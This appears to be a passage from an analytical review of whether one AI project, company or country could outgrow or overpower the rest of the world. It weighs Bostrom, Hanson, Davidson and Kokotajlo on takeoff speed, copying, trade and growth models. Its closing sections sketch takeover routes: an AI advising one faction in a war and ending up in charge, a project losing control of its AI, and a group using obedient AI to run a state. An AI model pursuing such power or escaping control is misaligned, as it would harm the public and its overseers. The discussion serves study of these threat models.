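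Finally, rivals must not share in the gains. Yudkowsky thought this most likely if there were only a few leading projects, they kept their results secret, and their AI systems were too different to use one another's improvements. The field has since become less like this. Most leading language models use versions of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and companies can train their models on one another's answers. Yudkowsky had already conceded that chess programs improved faster once programmers shared their code. He still expected one project to win, because very high returns would outweigh everything else. His example, which he calls implausibly extreme, is a trick that leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within five seconds of its discovery, which is probably too soon for any rival to find the same trick.

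### Bostrom's race between lead and takeoff

Bostrom compares the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff, his term for the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts three months and the leading project is six months ahead, it finishes before the next project begins. If the takeoff lasts ten years, several projects will be going through it together. According to Katja Grace's summary of his book, the leading project in a technology has historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

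A project can also win without finishing first by such a wide margin. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. The leader's advantage is then

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If one AI project is six months ahead of another and capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 67 million times. A fixed lead in time therefore becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, but whether it is enough to overtake the world depends on what the added capability lets the leader do.

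Bostrom expects the takeoff to last between minutes and a few years. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on takeoff speed, gives his reasons. Once AI reaches human level, it will attract more money and researchers, and its owners can buy many times more hardware. The AI may then reach what he calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do. But Grace points out that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast. An AI that contributes more than its project's staff may still contribute far less than all other researchers combined.

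### Hanson's reply

Hanson's 2014 response to the book centers on that comparison with everyone else. If a project does a thousandth of the world's AI research and a discovery doubles its productivity, it still does only about two thousandths. To pull ahead, it has to innovate faster than all its rivals combined, who are also trying as hard as they can. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this helps the rivals too. The project could keep its discoveries to itself, but it would then give up the income from selling them, which it needs to grow. Grace makes a similar point about writing, whose inventor could have hoped to gain power by keeping it secret but would probably have done better to share it.

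Hanson also had factual reasons to doubt that any project could make such a leap. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage with fifteen of them. Hanson thought that a mind consists of many separate parts, that a system's overall architecture matters less than its many details, and that better algorithms mostly depend on better hardware. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

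AI research has since badly weakened the first of these premises. Hanson concluded from it that a project would need better versions of thousands of parts to improve intelligence. But a single model, trained at first mostly to predict text, can now translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. More computing power or a better training method improves many of these abilities at once. Hanson also wrote in 2014 that people were bad at writing software that makes more software, which is no longer true.

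The evidence on architecture is mixed. The transformer made a large difference, which counts against Hanson. But Google published it, and OpenAI, then a much smaller organization, used it to take the lead in language models. Much of the later progress has come from larger models and many improvements in training, as Hanson would have expected.

Hanson's premise about hardware has held up well, and it makes it less likely that a small team will rise to dominance. He doubted that a project the size of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or a few tens of billions in today's money, could produce enough innovation. Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity are many times larger. A single company may well build an AI that outperforms people at most mental work, but by then it will probably be one of the world's largest companies. A small team could overcome this disadvantage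 by finding a way to train leading models with a thousandth of the usual computing power. If the method leaked, however, larger rivals could apply it to a thousand times as much hardware.

The leading companies' behavior also fits what Hanson wrote about isolation. They sell access to their models and fund the next ones with the revenue and the investment it attracts. Their rivals can use the same models to write code. But a company might keep its best model private if that model became worth more to its own research than to customers.

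### How a leader could outgrow everyone else

Hanson's objection is weaker when the actor is already large. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a leading country could come to produce nearly everything without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative and sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

Today an economy's growth is limited by its number of workers, which rises slowly. If AI and robots could do all work, an economy could use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output and also improve the technology. Suppose that the growth rate is then proportional to output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If Y is output and k is a constant, the growth rate is kY, and output rises each year by

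dY/dt = kY²

Dividing by Y² and adding up the changes from the start, when output is Y₀, gives

1/Y₀ − 1/Y = kt

which rearranges to

Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kY₀), when output becomes unlimited. An economy that starts twice as large reaches that point in half the time. Suppose k is 0.03, the leader starts with an output of 2, and the follower starts with 1. At first, the leader grows by 6% a year and the follower by 3%.

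| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 15 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 16.5 | 200 | 2.0 | 99% |
| 16.7 | unlimited | 2 | 100% |

When the leader's output becomes unlimited, the follower's has only doubled. The follower is on the same path, always 16.7 years behind. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the leader would have stayed twice as large.

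Unlimited output is impossible, so the equation can hold only until the economy reaches physical or technological limits. The follower would then begin to catch up. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

The equation implies that most small newcomers would fail to catch up. If k is the same for everyone, an actor a millionth as large as the rest of the world has a growth rate a millionth as high. It can overtake the rest only if its methods are good enough to make it grow faster despite its size. Suppose an actor that size starts at a rate of 100% a year while the rest of the world starts at 3%. It would overtake the rest in just under a year, but it would go from 1% of the total to half in only about 50 minutes. Nobody can build factories that quickly, so physical limits would slow its growth long before then. The equation may describe two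 large economies for a while, but it is little help in predicting how a tiny one would finish its rise.

### Davidson's objections to his own argument

Trade is the first difficulty. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market prices. If the other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large, which would grow faster than the United States. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

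Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share rose from about 1% to 8%. A similar eightfold gain would take the ratio of American output to everyone else's from 1 to 3 today to 8 to 3, or 73% of the world total. But one country's rise over four centuries is weak evidence that such a gain would happen. Davidson also suggests that the United States and its allies could act together. The countries he lists (the US, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) produce about 50.5% of world output, which is barely a majority. With prices adjusted for the cost of living, they produce well under half.

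No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes machines from the Dutch company ASML, factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and specialized suppliers elsewhere. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of the total and could still outgrow the rest. If its output later doubled every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss. It could also cut its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. This works only if the leader could rebuild the missing industries about as quickly as the others could replace what it had supplied.

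Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024 with a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing time to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. To stop the copying, the government would have to forbid its own companies from making many profitable sales.

The country would also have to keep the new industries at home. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable if it worked with them. It might, for example, direct German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany, where the government could tax them. If several AI companies competed for this work, the factory owners might keep most of the profits. Davidson expects that keeping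 the industries at home would take a large, coordinated effort. A small group that had seized the government might make that effort, and so might an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries and already restricted their access to AI chips.

Davidson's last objection is that partners may refuse to start outgrowing others if they foresee that some of them could be outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He doubts that this would stop a single country, whose government can prevent part of it from breaking away, or an alliance with a strong shared ideology.

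A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their output, their shares would not change, but a country with 90% of output could secure 90% of the energy before the others caught up. If the first to arrive could claim nearly all of it, a smaller lead would be enough to secure a lasting advantage.

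### Whether automated research would leak less

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputed the view that one project can win only through a sudden jump in ability. He later replied to Davidson, who he thinks overestimates how much copying helps rivals catch up. Kokotajlo argued that people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If they take a year to copy a product while the leader's AI makes progress at 100 times the normal rate, the copy is a century of normal progress behind.

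He also expects fewer leaks. Once AI systems do the research, few or no people would need to know the important details, so rivals would have almost nobody to hire or bribe. It should be easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people, and the leader's AI would be better at defending against hackers.

Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that it would speed up copying as well as invention. Kokotajlo replied that AI from six months earlier would be too far behind to help much. Davidson partly agreed, estimating that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. But he argued that software improvements will eventually slow, and followers will then have AI that is nearly as good. If building the new factories and robots takes many more years,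 followers have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the leader to control more than half of the useful physical capital by then. The two therefore disagree mainly about how fast machines could build more machines.

Kokotajlo's argument applies better to know-how than to the trained model, which is a set of files that a thief can copy quickly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally rate between levels two and three. AI may help them improve their security, but the leader would have to be secure before its takeoff, when it would still lack the superior defenses that Kokotajlo expects.

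### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could overtake the world, and calls this unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then using its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favorable rules or sabotage its rivals. The monopoly would give it control of nearly all of the world's mental work, since AI would by then do far more of that work than people.

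But the company would still need machines, buildings and energy to produce goods. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, which no company could buy. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. It would end up with $512 trillion if its machines could double in number every month by building more of themselves, but only about $1.7 trillion if they doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI could do all mental work.

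Davidson later raised his estimate of the company's chances, because it would have to expand this fast only after a burst of improvement in its software, when its AI would be much better at designing robots. Doubling might also speed up with experience. If the doubling time halved with every three doublings, the company could start with a doubling time of about 2.4 months and still succeed. But in the case he thought most plausible, a company with a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital would have to double its capital about every 17 days on average. He said he would still bet against the company succeeding.

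Suppliers could also demand a large part of the gains. ASML could refuse to sell its machines cheaply to the leading AI company and wait six months for the next one. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could respond by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson expects replacing ASML would still take many months, which is most of the time the leader has.

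Compared with a country, a company could more easily coordinate its decisions and refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But a government would have strong reasons to step in before the company's industry became larger than the rest of the country's, since that industry could also produce weapons.

### Choosing what to compare it with

Much of this dispute is about whether past cases apply at all. Yudkowsky complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the past cases that support its view. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares AI with the steady improvement of computer chips, and Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming and industry. An online commenter compared it with prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Each of them can call their comparison the outside view, and there is no obvious way to tell which is right.

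Yudkowsky prefers to model causes because a pattern can fail once someone changes the conditions that produced it, an argument he borrows from the economist Robert Lucas, who made it in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When American policymakers accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the relationship changed. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why one of his charts showed computers improving at the same pace even after they were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Yudkowsky thought the pace should change if such machines designed the chips.

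Hanson answers that it is far too easy to invent new theories about the distant future. He wants people to test their concepts on familiar cases first, and expects them to find reasons why the old rules don't apply this time. Hanson and Yudkowsky both have a point. Yudkowsky explained why Engelbart's laboratory failed only after the fact, and he concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But Hanson's reading of the past led him to a mistaken forecast about human-level AI.

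Yudkowsky argues that past cases become a poor guide when the new case differs from them more than they differ from one another. The relevant differences are in what caused the earlier outcomes. Manufacturers needed one to three years to copy a major innovation because engineers had to study it, redesign it and set up production. Those figures are a reasonable starting point for a rival copying a new chip, which requires the same work, but not for one stealing a trained model, which doesn't. History can therefore help estimate parts of an event that has no precedent as a whole.

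Forecasters can also make it harder to choose a reference class that suits the answer they want. They can state which cases belong, and why, before looking up how those cases ended, apply the same rule to failures, and report the results for several classes. Suppose that 0.1% of ordinary companies achieve some extreme outcome, but half of projects like the first humans would. Someone who gives a 5% chance that AI belongs with the first humans gets an overall estimate of 2.6%, while someone who gives it a 1% chance gets 0.6%. Better statistics on ordinary companies would hardly change either estimate, so the two should argue about why they chose 5% and 1%.

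### What each route to power would need

A project could try to dominate by outgrowing everyone, by seizing power, or by gaining control of an existing state.

| Needs | Market growth | Seizure | Control of a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Own most productive capital before rivals match its AI | Disable opponents before they can strike back | Secure obedience before opponents can remove it |
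| Secrecy | Hide its methods while selling products | Hide its plans and weapons until it attacks | Hide its intentions, but not its technology |
| Physical resources | Factories, robots, energy and raw materials | Weapons and a way to hold territory | Mostly in place already |
| No effective resistance from | Governments and suppliers | Nuclear-armed states | Officials, soldiers, courts and voters |

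Of the ways a small AI project could overtake the world, growing through the market needs the most physical resources, unless prices change suddenly. Christiano suggested that if AI research became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely because investors would have to fail to anticipate it. The company would also hold this wealth only on paper, and would need courts and governments to protect it.

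Seizing control could take less time and capital but would meet the strongest resistance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists technologies that people expect advanced AI to provide, including drone swarms, defenses against nuclear missiles, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's argument that military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which take time to build. Rivals who feared defeat might also sabotage the leader's data centers or strike them with missiles before it could attack.

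Nuclear weapons are an obstacle even to an actor with an enormous economy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either. Davidson replied that a large enough lead in technology would eventually let the leader destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could use them. That may be so, but the leader would then have one more technology to develop before anyone stopped it.

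An AI might avoid much of this resistance by using other people's armies, as Cortés did. In a comment in Grace's reading group, Kokotajlo suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. The AI would then need persuasion and good strategy more than its own weapons. Even a project that won the race to build such an AI might not end up in power, because it could lose control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very rapid self-improvement makes this loss of control more likely.

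Gaining control of a state would shorten the rise the most. A project with one hundred-millionth of world output has to raise its log-odds by 18.4 to reach half of world output. If it gained full control of the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, it would gain 17.3 of that at once, leaving 1.1. It would also control the country's army, tax system and nuclear weapons.

Davidson describes how a small group could use AI systems that obey only the group to run the government and much of the economy, so that it would no longer depend on officials who might refuse its orders. In Kokotajlo's more gradual scenario, a company persuades the government during a race with China to combine all American AI computing in one national project, which the company's own managers or AI then run. Existing institutions would remain in place, and many people might support the plan on national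 security grounds.

Whoever gained control would still have to keep it, against rivals inside the state and other countries. The government could also act before anyone gained control. Bostrom expects major powers to monitor or take over AI projects if they see a takeoff coming, though they might overlook a small secret one. If a government took over the leading project and used it to dominate the world, the winner would be a state that was already large.
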